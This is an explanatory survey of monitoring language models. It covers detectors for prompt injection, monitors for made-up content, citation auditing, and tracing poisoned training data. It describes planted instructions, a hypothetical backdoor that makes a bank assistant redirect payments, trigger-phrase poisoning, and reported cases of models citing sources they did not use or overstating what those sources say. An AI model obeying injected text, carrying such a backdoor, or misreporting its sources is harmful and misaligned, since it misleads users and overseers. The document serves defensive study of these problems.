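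AT2 still measures only influence. It learns from the effects of deleting text, and its training data doesn't include any judgment of whether a response was true or authorised.

### Detecting an attack from attention

*Attention Tracker* (Hung, Ko and colleagues, 2024) looked for prompt injection in the attention weights at the last token of the prompt, just before the model begins to answer. In some heads, an injection moved attention from the original instruction towards the planted one. The paper calls this shift the distraction effect, and it was larger for types of attack that succeeded more often.

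To find these heads, they gave each model 30 random sentences, with and without an added line telling it to ignore the previous instruction. They kept a head if its attention to the original instruction satisfied

mean(normal) − 4 × SD(normal) > mean(attack) + 4 × SD(attack)

where SD is the standard deviation. The detector averages the attention that the chosen heads give to the instruction and raises an alarm when the average is too low. The alarm depends on which part of the prompt receives attention, so it comes close to a provenance-only check.

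In *PIShield*, Zou, Liu and colleagues (2025) used the model's representations instead. They trained a small classifier, called a probe, on the vector at the last token of a text, using 10,000 clean texts and 10,000 with an instruction inserted. In their tests, the probe missed 1.4% of attacks and flagged 0.5% of clean texts. The method failed on a version of Llama 3.1 8B that had not been trained to follow instructions. This suggests the probe relies on how a model represents instructions, which makes it a content check. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that it may also flag harmless instructions, which would include an emailed request that the user wants the agent to carry out.

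The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic researchers introduced in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, translates a vector from the middle of a model into words. The researchers measured how a small change to a layer's vector alters the model's final vectors at the same position and later ones. They averaged this over 1,000 prompts to get a matrix J for each layer. For a vector h, the lens computes

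lens(h) = softmax(W × norm(J × h))

where W is the matrix that the model itself uses to turn its final vector into word predictions, norm rescales the vector, and softmax turns the results into probabilities. The top-ranked words are those that h makes the model more likely to produce, now or later. In one example, the lens revealed that a model had represented suspicious search results as a prompt injection.

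### Was an attack present, or did it work?

In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) of the security company Operant AI compared these three detectors and two others on the same prompts. They used two open models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B, with 2,000 attacks and 1,000 benign prompts for each. Every prompt stated a task, such as summarising a support ticket, then gave the outside text under its own heading.

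They also had another model judge whether each response carried out the planted instruction. It judged that 800 attacks on Qwen and 569 on Gemma succeeded. The researchers had replaced some failed attacks with stronger versions that worked, so these counts don't show how often attacks would normally succeed.

The two additional detectors are also probes. The exposure probe is trained to detect whether an agent's latest tool result contained an injection. The role probe adapts the work of Ye and colleagues on role confusion and measures how far the model represents outside text as if it were a system message. The table gives each detector's AUROC against the same benign prompts.

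| Detector | Qwen, successful attacks | Qwen, unsuccessful | Gemma, successful attacks | Gemma, unsuccessful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Exposure probe | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |
| Role probe | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| Jacobian lens | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
| PIShield | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |

Attention Tracker was the best detector of successful attacks on both models and did poorly on unsuccessful ones, while PIShield showed the reverse pattern. A model has to draw on a planted instruction to carry it out, and Attention Tracker measures roughly that. If the model ignores the instruction, the shift in attention is smaller and harder to detect. PIShield responds to the presence of an instruction, whether or not the model follows it. A blatant attack that tells the model to ignore all its rules is probably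 easy for PIShield's probe to detect and for the model to refuse.

The Jacobian lens detector checks whether words such as "injection", "fake" and "fraud" rank highly. On successful attacks against Gemma, it did little better than guessing. Finding no trace of suspicion inside the model should not reassure an overseer, since an attack may work because the model does not represent it as an attack.

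Probes that read internal representations can also measure influence. The exposure probe and the role probe are both of this kind, and both did better on successful attacks. Gupta and Tembey also cite a study that trained separate probes for the presence of an injection and for its success. The first detected injections perfectly but was much worse at predicting which of them would succeed (AUROC 0.707). The probe trained on success reached 0.953. A model's representations can therefore contain information about both presence and success, and the training labels determine which one a probe reads.

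Which detector is better depends on the overseer's purpose. PIShield suits someone who wants to quarantine suspicious pages, and on all Gemma attacks together it scored 0.935 against Attention Tracker's 0.707. Attention Tracker is more useful for finding out whether a planted instruction is taking effect. However, successful and unsuccessful attacks also differed in wording, length and type, which may explain part of the pattern. Neither detector measures whether an instruction has authority, so either may flag a file whose instructions the user asked the agent to follow.

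### Long tool results

Gupta and Tembey gave every prompt a clear boundary between the task and the outside text. Kawasaki and Lee (2026), in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, tested Attention Tracker on AgentDojo, where injections sit inside long tool results. Attention Tracker's average AUROC across five models with up to 9 billion parameters was 0.57, compared with 0.97 on a set of short prompts. They used only 51 AgentDojo cases, but Zou and colleagues had found a similar problem with long documents, where Attention Tracker flagged 98–99% of clean texts.

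With Llama 3 8B, the attention scores for clean and attacked AgentDojo cases largely overlapped. A likely reason is that a long tool result draws attention away from the user's request even when the result is harmless, because the agent needs it to do the task. For example, an agent looking for Alice's number in a long list of payees has to attend to the list.

Comparing 0.57 with 0.949 overstates the difference from the previous experiment. Kawasaki and Lee did not separate successful attacks from failed ones, so the fairer comparison is with Attention Tracker's scores on all attacks, which were 0.794 for Qwen and 0.707 for Gemma.

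They also trained a classifier that gives each head its own weight and can use heads whose attention to the user's request rises during an attack. It scored 0.94 on AgentDojo when trained on AgentDojo data, but only 0.62–0.65 when trained on other data. A company that wants to monitor an agent this way would therefore need examples of attacks on that kind of agent.

### Detecting made-up content

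Attention might also reveal when a model invents something. If a summary of the café's page gives opening hours that the page does not contain, the model may have drawn less on the page while writing them. Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, tested this idea with a ratio for each head and each new token:

lookback ratio = A(context) / [A(context) + A(new)]

Here A(context) is the average attention weight on a token in the supplied text, and A(new) is the average weight on a token the model has already written. GPT-4o marked the made-up parts of Llama-2-7B's responses, and the researchers trained a linear classifier on the ratios from all 1,024 heads.

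A classifier trained on question answering reached an AUROC of 0.85 on summaries, and one trained on summaries reached 0.82 on questions. Probes on the model's vectors did about as well. These scores are for passages that had already been marked out. When the classifiers had to scan responses eight tokens at a time, as a live monitor would, they scored 0.66 in both directions. In *AggTruth*, Matys, Eliasz and colleagues (2025) later retrained the classifier on summaries with the original script and got only 0.52 on questions.

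In *ReDeEP*, Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024) found a reason why attention patterns alone can fail to reveal invented content. They studied the same model when it had accurate documents. Its heads sometimes failed to attend to the right text, but more often they attended to it and the model lost the information later. The feed-forward layers, which process each position separately and store much of what the model learned in training, also added too much of that stored knowledge. For example, the café's page may give an opening time of nine and the right heads may attend to it, but the model may still write "eight" because that was more common in its training data.

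ReDeEP therefore combines attention with representations. One score compares the vectors of the tokens that received the most attention with the vector of the token being processed. Another measures how much the feed-forward layers change the model's prediction of the next word.

A classifier trained on one model's heads is hard to use on another model, because heads with similar functions are in different positions. *LEMON* (Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues, 2026) compared the lookback ratios of Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B on the same made-up token. Both models have 32 layers of 32 heads, but the correlation between heads in the same position was 0.04.

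Their monitor, LEMON, is a neural network that treats the heads within a layer as interchangeable. It represents the text as a graph, with tokens as points and attention weights on the links between them. They tested it on 16 models and six datasets, always on models it had not been trained on. LEMON also uses the probability the model assigned to each token it wrote, which reflects the model's confidence but does not identify a source.

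The table shows how well different monitors detected made-up content when the researchers trained on five models and tested on a sixth.

| Monitor | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Lookback Lens | 0.515 |
| Token probabilities alone | 0.598 |
| LEMON, probabilities without attention | 0.645 |
| LEMON, attention without probabilities | 0.656 |
| LEMON, both | 0.694 |

Attention and probabilities each help detect made-up passages, and LEMON adds less than 8% to response generation time. But with an AUROC of 0.694, it ranks a sound passage as more suspicious than a made-up one about three times in ten.

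### Are these classifiers still provenance-only?

A classifier trained on attention maps can change its verdict when only the text changes, because the queries and keys that determine the attention weights depend on what the text means. The classifier is therefore not automatically provenance-only, even though an attention map contains no words.

The training labels are a larger problem. AT2 learns to predict the effect of removing a source, while Lookback Lens and LEMON learn to predict which passages a reader would call made up. Those two can therefore use any pattern that tends to accompany such passages, even one unrelated to sources.

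Bar-Shalom and colleagues also tested LEMON on ten models that were answering questions from memory, with no document in the prompt. Its average AUROC was 0.677, almost as high as with documents. The score can't have measured whether the models neglected a document, because there was none. LEMON may have learned signs of uncertainty instead. Token probabilities alone scored only 0.538 on these questions, so the attention patterns probably contain some of those signs.

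The injection classifiers show a related problem. Using one small model, Kawasaki and Lee compared the head weights their classifier learned from different datasets. The weights from AgentDojo were barely similar to those from the other datasets (cosine similarity 0.06–0.17), although repeated samples from AgentDojo gave fairly similar weights (0.80). For about 42% of heads, the classifier treated more attention to the user's request as a sign of attack, the opposite of the distraction effect. A classifier that measured reliance on untrusted text should depend on roughly the same heads across datasets, as AT2's coefficients seem to. The AgentDojo sample was small, so the exact figures are uncertain.

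Response length can also bias a classifier. Matys and colleagues point out that the share of attention on a source passage falls as a response gets longer, because there is more text to attend to. A classifier could therefore learn to flag the end of every long answer. To correct for this, they add the passage's share of the total text as an input.

These classifiers can also miss a mistake in the source. If the café's page gives the wrong opening time and the model copies it, the attention map could look almost the same as it would with the right time.

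An experimenter could run two tests of what such a classifier measures. Replacing "nine" with "ten" on the page should barely change the score if the model copies both times equally faithfully. Removing the page's effect on the answer should change the score, even if the answer stays the same. Gupta and Tembey recommend similar tests for injection detectors, using matched attacks and direct interventions on the model. Without such tests, an alarm is a reason to compare the summary with the café's page, but not good evidence that the model ignored the page.

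## Which parts of citation checking can be done without reading the source?

Many AI systems attach citations to their answers so that readers can check claims against their sources. Suppose an assistant writes that Alice's café opens at nine on Saturdays and links to a web page. Checking that citation means finding out five things, only some of which require reading the page.

| Question | What answers it | Does someone have to read the source? |
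|---|---|---|
| Does the source exist? | A database entry or a working link | No, apart from its title and authors |
| Did the system retrieve it? | The log of the run | No |
| Does it support the claim? | A comparison of the claim with the source | Yes |
| Did the model rely on it? | An experiment that changes the source and reruns the model | Only to find what to change |
| Is the claim true? | Other evidence about the world | Yes, and usually more than this source |

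### Looking up the source

Software can do most of the checking that a source exists, because it only has to look up a title or a link. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, looked for invented references in all 17,842 papers from the 2024 and 2025 meetings of three conferences on language technology. Their software compared the titles of cited works with four databases. If no entry was at least 90% similar, one of the researchers searched for the work by hand. They found at least one invented reference in 295 papers, 20 from 2024 and 275 from 2025. The true number is probably higher, because the software checked only some of the references and the researchers gave authors the benefit of the doubt.

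Relying on the software alone would have meant accusing ten times as many papers. It flagged 2,950 papers, often because it had misread a reference in a PDF or because a cited title differed slightly from the database entry. Databases can also make an invented work look real. Google Scholar listed a nonexistent paper that other papers had cited.

Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tested five checking tools on 104 references from three documents. Thirty-three of the references were invented or had problems such as the wrong authors or an incorrect identifier.

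| Tool | Problem references found (of 33) | Sound references wrongly flagged (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

The test is too small to rank the tools reliably, but each flagged more than a quarter of the sound references. The causes of these false flags included misread PDFs, incomplete reference details and gaps in the databases. A tool that relies on databases alone can't distinguish an invented report from a real one missing from those databases.

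More thorough searching helps. In *CiteAudit*, Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) built a checker that searches the web, then consults scholarly databases if the results are inconclusive. On references collected from real manuscripts and scholarly records, it found 444 of 467 faulty references and wrongly flagged 149 of 2,889 sound ones. GPT-5.2 wrongly flagged 1,379 of the same sound references, although it had flagged none of 3,586 in a test built from clean database entries.

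People disagree about what should happen after a citation is confirmed to be invented. The programme chairs of ACL 2026, one of the three conferences, rejected more than 100 already accepted papers after experts confirmed that cited works did not exist. Sakai and colleagues argue against automatic penalties because an author may have copied a bad entry from a database. Checkers can use a lookup to establish that a work is missing, but not to identify who invented it.

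Links are easier to test than references because a program can request the page. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested links from ten commercial systems in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*. Two of the systems were deep research agents, which search the web over many steps and write long reports with citations. Between 5% and 18% of each system's links did not work. The researchers looked up each dead link in the Wayback Machine, a web archive, and counted it as invented if the archive had no copy. By this test, 3–13% of all links were invented, though a few may have led to real pages that were never archived.

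Rao and colleagues also gave three models a link checker to use while writing. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Another 10–20% of links gave no clear result, for example because a site blocked automated requests. Most dead links can therefore be fixed without reading the source, but the checker accepts any page that loads.

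A real source may even contradict the claim it is cited for. *MagTrace* (2026), a study of how well AI systems extract materials' magnetic properties from the scientific literature, compared claims with the abstracts of the papers cited for them. When a model cited papers from memory, 17% of the available abstracts contradicted the claim. With a search tool, 5–7% did.

### What the log shows

The log of a run lists the searches a system made and the pages it fetched. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) used logs to discard citations to pages a research agent had never retrieved. The logs also contained the text the agent received, so the researchers did not have to download pages that might have changed or moved behind a paywall.

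A log can contain information about citations that is missing from the finished report. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, found that GPT-5.6 Luna opened only 19% of the pages it cited, though it may have seen extracts from the others in its search results. *Unraveling the Ai2 Asta Scholarly Research Assistant Citation System* (2026) found that for half of the queries, the assistant cited more works than the number of relevant publications its main search had retrieved, so some of the citations must have come from another stage.

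If an assistant never fetched a café's page, it can't have taken the café's opening time from that page during the run. But a log entry for the page doesn't show that the assistant relied on it.

### Comparing the claim with the source

In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) at the professional services firm PwC measured how well a working link indicates that the cited page supports the claim. They collected reports that 14 models had written with citations. A program tested each link, and a language model then judged whether the page was on the right topic and whether it supported the specific facts in the claim. The table shows four of the models.

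| Model | Link works | Page is on topic | Page supports the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

Across the 11 commercial models, links worked at least 94% of the time, but the linked pages supported the facts only 39–77% of the time. Support fell when models were allowed to search more. When GPT-5.4 could make 2 tool calls, the cited pages supported 79% of its claims, but with 150 calls they supported only 17%. For Claude Opus 4.6, support fell from 80% to 58%. More than 92% of both models' links worked throughout, so someone who checked only whether the links worked would have missed the decline.

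The exact percentages are less certain than the gap. The researchers calibrated the judge by reviewing 50 to 100 of its decisions by hand, which is a small check for thousands of citations. Two rules also probably lowered the scores. The judge had to count a claim as unsupported when it was uncertain, and the software applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, including sentences that the model may not have meant it to cover.

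Singha Roy and colleagues at New York University independently tested newer models on a harder form of the same question. They asked whether a report's conclusions are stronger than its cited documents, taken together, justify. For each conclusion, one AI agent searches the documents for support and another searches for limits and contrary findings. A judge then rates how much the conclusion overstates the combined evidence, from 1 (no overstatement) to 5.

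One report concluded that one image-generation method looked more promising than its main rival. Two of the cited papers supported this, but those papers and others also included results showing that the conclusion held only under some conditions. The claim could have passed a check that looked at each citation separately.

On the largest of the study's four question sets, 27% of GPT-5.6 Sol's conclusions were materially overstated (a score of 3 or more), compared with 52% for Claude Opus 5.5, 60% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 93% for Gemini Deep Research. These figures aren't comparable with PwC's because the two studies measured different things. They do show that newer models' conclusions still often go further than their sources support, and that detecting this can require reading documents other than the one cited beside the claim.

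### Which part of a research agent made the mistake?

Research agents often divide work among several models. A searcher summarises web pages, a researcher turns the summaries into notes, and an orchestrator writes the final report. A citation can go wrong at any stage. Even if the searcher correctly notes that a café opens at nine, the orchestrator may repeat the time but drop the citation or attach a different one.

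Hirsch and colleagues developed a way to find where such errors begin. A language model compares a sentence with the material that one component received, and looks for four kinds of mistake:

- The material does not support the sentence.
- The material supports it, but only through a statement that had no citation.
- The component left out the citation altogether.
- The component kept some citations, but not all the ones needed to support the sentence.

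If the component made none of these mistakes, the method repeats the test on whichever component supplied the material, and continues backward until it finds the error or reaches an original document.

In Nvidia's AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in final reports began with the orchestrator. The component that wrote the notes made mistakes more often, in 71% of its sampled sentences compared with 31% of the orchestrator's, but many faulty notes never reached the final report. About 70% of the orchestrator's errors in final reports were citation mistakes, and the rest were unsupported content. When Hirsch and colleagues told the orchestrator not to use uncited information, the share of claims supported by their citations rose from 64.5% to 69.6%.

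This method needs both provenance and content. The log records what each component received, but finding the passages behind a sentence requires reading. Once they are found, comparing citation numbers is simple. The model that did the reading agreed with human annotators on 76% of 50 sentences, so the method is better suited to finding a system's weak points than to assigning blame for a particular sentence.

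### Correct but not faithful

An assistant that learned the café's opening time in training could write "nine" without using any of the pages it retrieved, then cite one that happens to agree. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call this post-rationalisation. RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system retrieves documents for a model to use in its answer. Under their definition, a citation of a document is faithful if

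1. the document is among those the system retrieved,
2. the document supports the statement, and
3. the document causally affected the statement.

The second condition is citation correctness. Combining it with the third gives four cases.

| | The model relied on the page | The model did not rely on the page |
|---|---|---|
| **The page supports the claim** | The model read "nine" on the page and cited it. | The model already had "nine" from training and cited a page that agrees. |
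| **The page does not support the claim** | The page says that the kitchen opens at nine, and the model took this for the café. | The model already had "nine" from training and cited a page that only mentions the café. |

Only the top-left case is fully faithful, because the definition requires support as well as reliance. The two cases in the top row can produce the same answer with the same citation, so a reader can't tell them apart by reading the page. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) therefore argues that assessing faithfulness requires looking inside the model. It uses activation patching, which replaces some of a model's internal values to find out which components affect the citation. Researchers can also get evidence without looking inside the model, by changing the documents and running it again.

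### Planting a phrase

Wallat and colleagues took short phrases from a model's answers, added them to other documents and ran the model again. If the model now cited the altered document for the phrase, they took this as a sign of post-rationalisation. Command R+, a model built for this kind of task, cited the altered document in 12% of cases when that document was random and in 57% when it was relevant but previously uncited.

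Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment with a control. They asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, who played the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. The model answered "Heath Ledger" and cited a passage about the actor. They then added four words of that answer to the plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the summary, even though the passage about Ledger was still there.

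The control measures how often the model would cite the altered passage without the planted words:

attributable rate = P(cites the passage | words planted) − P(cites the passage | no words planted)

In the main version of the experiment, the researchers chose passages that the model had not cited for the claim, so the control rate was zero. The attributable rate was 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% on three question sets about Wikipedia articles, and 2.9% on one based on other web pages.

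The control mattered more in another version, where the researchers planted the words in a passage that the model had already cited for a different sentence. Without the planted words, the model cited this passage 100% of the time, because the researchers had chosen it on that basis. With them, it cited the passage somewhere in its new answer 79–90% of the time, which would look alarming without the control.

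Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same model, using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. None cited more faithfully by this measure, and one was 3 percentage points worse on the web pages. The experiment would probably have detected an improvement of 7 points or more. All the agents had to answer from the same five passages, so the result doesn't show how they cite when they search for themselves. It is still unsurprising, because an agent earned the same reward for a correct answer whichever passage it cited.

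### Does a moved citation show that the first source went unused?

The experiment can't support Khan and Bhuyan's claim that roughly one citation in seven on the Wikipedia questions was unfaithful. The model may have taken Ledger's name from the passage about him in both runs and chosen the citation separately, by matching words. In that case, the first citation was faithful and the second was not. The moved citation shows that a few words can determine which passage the model cites, but it doesn't show where the answer came from.

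Citing the altered passage may not be a mistake. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that the passage does contain the claim's words once the words are planted, and that the model was prompted to answer from the passages. They did not check by hand how often this explanation applies. A citation that stays in place is also weak evidence that the model relied on the passage, because a model that answered from memory could still cite the passage that best matches its answer.

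Changing the fact is a more direct test. In the café example, a tester would replace "nine" with "ten" on every retrieved page and ask again. If the assistant now says ten, it relied on the pages, whereas nine means it answered from memory of its training. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) did this with dates and other facts in *Cited but Unused*. Among the answers they could classify, the share that came from memory ranged from 1.2% for the smallest of six models to 15.7% for Llama 3.1 8B. In the four models that usually followed the citation format, 89–100% of the answers from memory still had a citation.

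These rates depend on how the tester changes the fact. For Qwen2.5-7B, moving a date by 2 to 5 years gave a rate of 4.6%, while moving it by 120 to 200 years gave 16.3%. A model may follow the page when the changed fact is plausible and fall back on memory when it is absurd, so the change itself can cause some of the behaviour the test is meant to measure. In about a quarter of cases, the largest Qwen model gave the false value but objected that the source seemed wrong. Because the test changes every page at once, it also can't show whether the model relied on the page it cited. All six models are small and date from 2024, so current models may behave differently.

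Abbas and colleagues also tried to detect answers from memory with small models trained to judge whether a text supports a claim. These did no better than chance, and they seem to have been weak checkers. The experiment had removed the original value from every passage, so the cited passages conflicted with the answers from memory, and a careful reader could have noticed. The researchers instead attribute the result to post-rationalisation, in which a model answers from memory and picks a citation that agrees with its answer. That explanation does hold for unaltered pages, which can agree with the answer whether or not the model used them.

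Context attribution, which scores passages by their influence on the answer, did little better. Leave-one-out scores detected answers given from memory with AUROCs of 0.54 to 0.67. Comparing the probability of the disputed word with and without the passages reached an average AUROC of 0.79, but Abbas and colleagues caution that this measures what the model already knew more than what it used.

### Who needs which check?

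Someone who wants to know when the café opens needs to check whether the cited page supports the answer. If the page lists the opening time as nine, it is equally good evidence whether the model read it before answering or found it afterwards. Checking that the page exists can save this reader time, because a page that never existed can't support anything, but if the link works, the reader still needs to read the page.

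A correctly cited page can be out of date, so the reader may also need to phone the café. A citation is only weak evidence that a claim is true. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026), ChatGPT's claims scored 3.47 for factual accuracy when the attached citation supported them, and 3.33 when only uncited search results supported them.

Uncited results matter to publishers, who may want credit when a system uses their work. A log can show that the system retrieved a publisher's page without citing it, but not whether the answer relied on that page.

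An auditor who wants to know how the system reaches its answers has to check whether the answers rely on the cited sources, as well as whether the sources support them. Suppose a company plans to keep its assistant accurate by updating the documents it searches. An assistant that answers from memory passes every check of support as long as the café opens at nine. If the café starts opening at ten and the company updates the page, the assistant may still say nine and cite the new page. Changing the time on a test copy of the page would reveal this problem before it misleads a customer.

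## Can poisoned training data be found by tracing a bad output back to it?

A payment can go wrong because of something the model learned in training. Suppose again that an attacker poisoned the training data with conversations in which the assistant alters account numbers whenever a request contains the word "owes". The payment meant for Alice goes to a stranger, and its log does not show why. An investigator who suspects the training data wants to know which examples caused the mistake and who supplied them.

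Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *Poison Forensics*, call tracing a bad output to poisoned training data the poison traceback problem. An investigator can use supplier records, influence scores and the text of the examples. Supplier records show who delivered each example, but they can't rule out any supplier, because every supplier's data shaped the same weights. Influence scores, which come from training-data attribution, estimate how much each example contributed to the bad output. Reading an example may reveal that its account number is wrong. Shan and colleagues use measured effects to find the poisoned examples, then supplier records to find where they entered, such as through a dishonest vendor or a breached server. They want very few false alarms, because one can lead to a false accusation.

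The search starts from an output someone already knows is wrong. Here the user has to notice that Alice never got her money, so someone has to judge content first, even if the rest of the search only measures effects.

### How to score a training example

The most direct test is to remove one example, train the model again and see whether the output changes. This is leave-one-out ablation, but each run is now a complete training run. Influence functions, an older statistical tool that Koh and Liang applied to neural networks in 2017, estimate the result from a single trained model. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, give the influence of a training example z on an output t as

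influence(z, t) ≈ (1/n) × ∇L(t)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × ∇L(z)

- L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts something. For t, it is high when the model finds the output unlikely.
- ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on z. It has one number for each weight, showing how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly.
- ∇L(t) is the same list for the output under investigation. The symbol ᵀ turns it on its side so that the multiplication gives a single number.
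- H is the Hessian, which describes how the gradients of the whole training set change as the weights move. Its inverse, H⁻¹, converts the pull of one example into an estimated shift in the weights. The shift is small where the other examples hold the weights firmly in place.
- n is the number of training examples, since each contributes one part in n to the average loss.

A positive score means that the model would assign the output a lower probability if it had been trained without z. For example, a model with one weight, gradients of 2 and 3, a Hessian of 0.5 and 1,000 training examples gives a score of 2 × 3 / (0.5 × 1,000) = 0.012. If the other examples constrained the weight ten times as strongly, the Hessian would be 5 and the score would fall to 0.0012.

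TracIn, which Pruthi and colleagues introduced in 2020, avoids the Hessian by following the training process. Whenever the model takes a training step on z, its loss on t rises or falls, and TracIn credits that change to z. The usual version estimates this from checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training:

TracIn(z, t) ≈ Σ η × [ ∇L(z) · ∇L(t) ]

The sum runs over the checkpoints, and η is the learning rate, which sets the training step size. The product of the two gradients is positive when a step that improves the model on z also makes t more likely. A planted "owes" conversation should score high on the wrong transfer, because learning to alter one account number helps the model alter another.

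These scores can depend heavily on chance. In *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, K and Søgaard (2021) trained small classifiers on images of handwritten zeros and ones, changing only the random starting weights. The correlation between two models' scores for the same examples averaged 0.78 for the checkpoint version of TracIn but only 0.02 for influence functions. It was only 0.04 when they retrained the model without each example, so approximating that retraining more accurately would not solve the problem. They recommend averaging scores over several model states. Training several copies of a large language model to investigate one output would rarely be affordable.

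### Why planted examples can score near zero

Poisoned examples usually work as a group, and the group can be tiny compared with the training set. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents to the training data, each containing a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

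Since 250 documents are enough to poison a model, an attacker who plants 500 has about 250 to spare. Removing any one of the 500 should change almost nothing, so each would have a leave-one-out score near zero even though together they cause the whole effect. The same problem arises when two documents state the same fact. Methods that compare gradients are less vulnerable to it because near-copies have similar gradients and get similar scores.

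Gradient methods have a different weakness, which Hammoudeh and Lowd call the low-loss penalty. They trained an image classifier on 10,000 photographs of frogs and aeroplanes, plus 150 handwritten zeros labelled "aeroplane". The classifier then called every new handwritten zero an aeroplane. The planted zeros clearly caused this, but none of the four standard methods consistently ranked them among the five most influential images. The zeros were so alike that the model learned them quickly, after which their loss was low and their gradients were tiny. Both formulas above multiply by the gradient, so they gave these images low scores.

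Hammoudeh and Lowd correct this by dividing each gradient by its length, so only its direction counts. TracIn's product then becomes a cosine similarity. With this change, the five top-ranked images were consistently handwritten zeros. The method also found nearly all of the 50 examples planted in a film-review dataset of about 67,000, and nearly all the recordings planted in a speech-recognition test.

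Influence scores, which estimate how much each training example affected an output, can also help identify which outputs an attacker targeted. An ordinary output has many weak influences and few strong ones, while a targeted output has an unusual cluster of very strong ones. One procedure measures how far each score lies above the median and ranks outputs by, for example, the tenth-largest of these distances. With that cutoff, an attack that used fewer than ten examples would be hard to notice. After flagging an output, the procedure removes the most influential examples and retrains the model until it stops making that mistake. An investigator could use this to search a bank assistant's past transfers for suspicious ones before any customer complains.

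### Searching for groups and suppliers

Shan and colleagues repeatedly split the training data in two and discard a part that the bad output does not depend on, instead of scoring each example separately.

1. For each example, the method computes a gradient that estimates how the model's weights would change if it had learned nothing from that example. It then groups the examples into two clusters with similar gradients.
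2. It makes the model approximately forget one cluster by training it to give every answer equal probability on those examples, while keeping its performance on the rest.
3. It repeats the input that caused the mistake. If the model is at least as confident in the wrong answer as before, the method declares the cluster innocent and removes it from the search.
4. It splits the remaining examples again, and stops when it can clear no more.

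In tests with image classifiers and a malware detector, the method found 96.8–99.9% of the poisoned examples, and 98.4–99.8% of the examples it flagged were poisoned. Ordinary influence functions stayed below 69% on both measures in one of these tests. The method doesn't interpret what an example depicts, so it is close to a provenance-only check. But in the tests where the attacker could also change labels, 10% of the training data was poisoned, a far larger share than was needed to poison the language models.

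An investigator who mainly wants to know who was responsible can score suppliers instead. *UTrace* (Rose, Lycklama and colleagues, 2024) covers organisations, such as hospitals, that train a model together without sharing their data. One existing method makes the model forget each organisation's data in turn, but it can fail when two organisations supply the same poison, because the attack survives whichever one the model forgets. UTrace uses the corrected gradient scores described above and rates each organisation by the average of its highest-scoring examples. Averaging over all its examples would hide a few poisoned ones among thousands of clean ones.

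The table shows the share of malicious organisations that UTrace accused in tests with ten organisations and an image classifier. The researchers set the threshold so that the model's ordinary mistakes would rarely lead to an accusation.

| Attack | One malicious organisation | Four malicious organisations |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets: images with a visible patch and a wrong label | 99.8% | 95.5% |
| Subpopulation: wrong labels for a group of similar images | 72.2% | 24.0% |
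| Witches' Brew: slightly altered images with correct labels | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Sleeper Agent: slightly altered images with correct labels | 35.3% | 0.2% |

UTrace did much worse when the attacker left the labels correct, and worse still when several organisations carried out the attack together. But in the Witches' Brew tests, a malicious organisation always had the highest score of the ten, even when that score was too low for an accusation. An investigator could therefore use the ranking to decide whose data to examine first, although it would be poor grounds for ending a contract. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2025) presents a similar tool for systems in which participants train on their own data and send in only their model updates.

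### Honest examples can be influential too

An unpoisoned training conversation about a bank transfer teaches the model where an account number goes and how to call the payment tool. The model also needs those skills to make a wrong transfer, so tracing that transfer back to the training data can give many clean examples high scores.

Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Δ-Influence*, try to separate poisoned training examples from clean ones by altering a misclassified image. They give it a random label, blur or rotate it, and recompute every training example's influence. The scores of poisoned examples should fall after nearly every such change, because it breaks the link between the trigger and the wrong label. The scores of clean examples should show no consistent trend.

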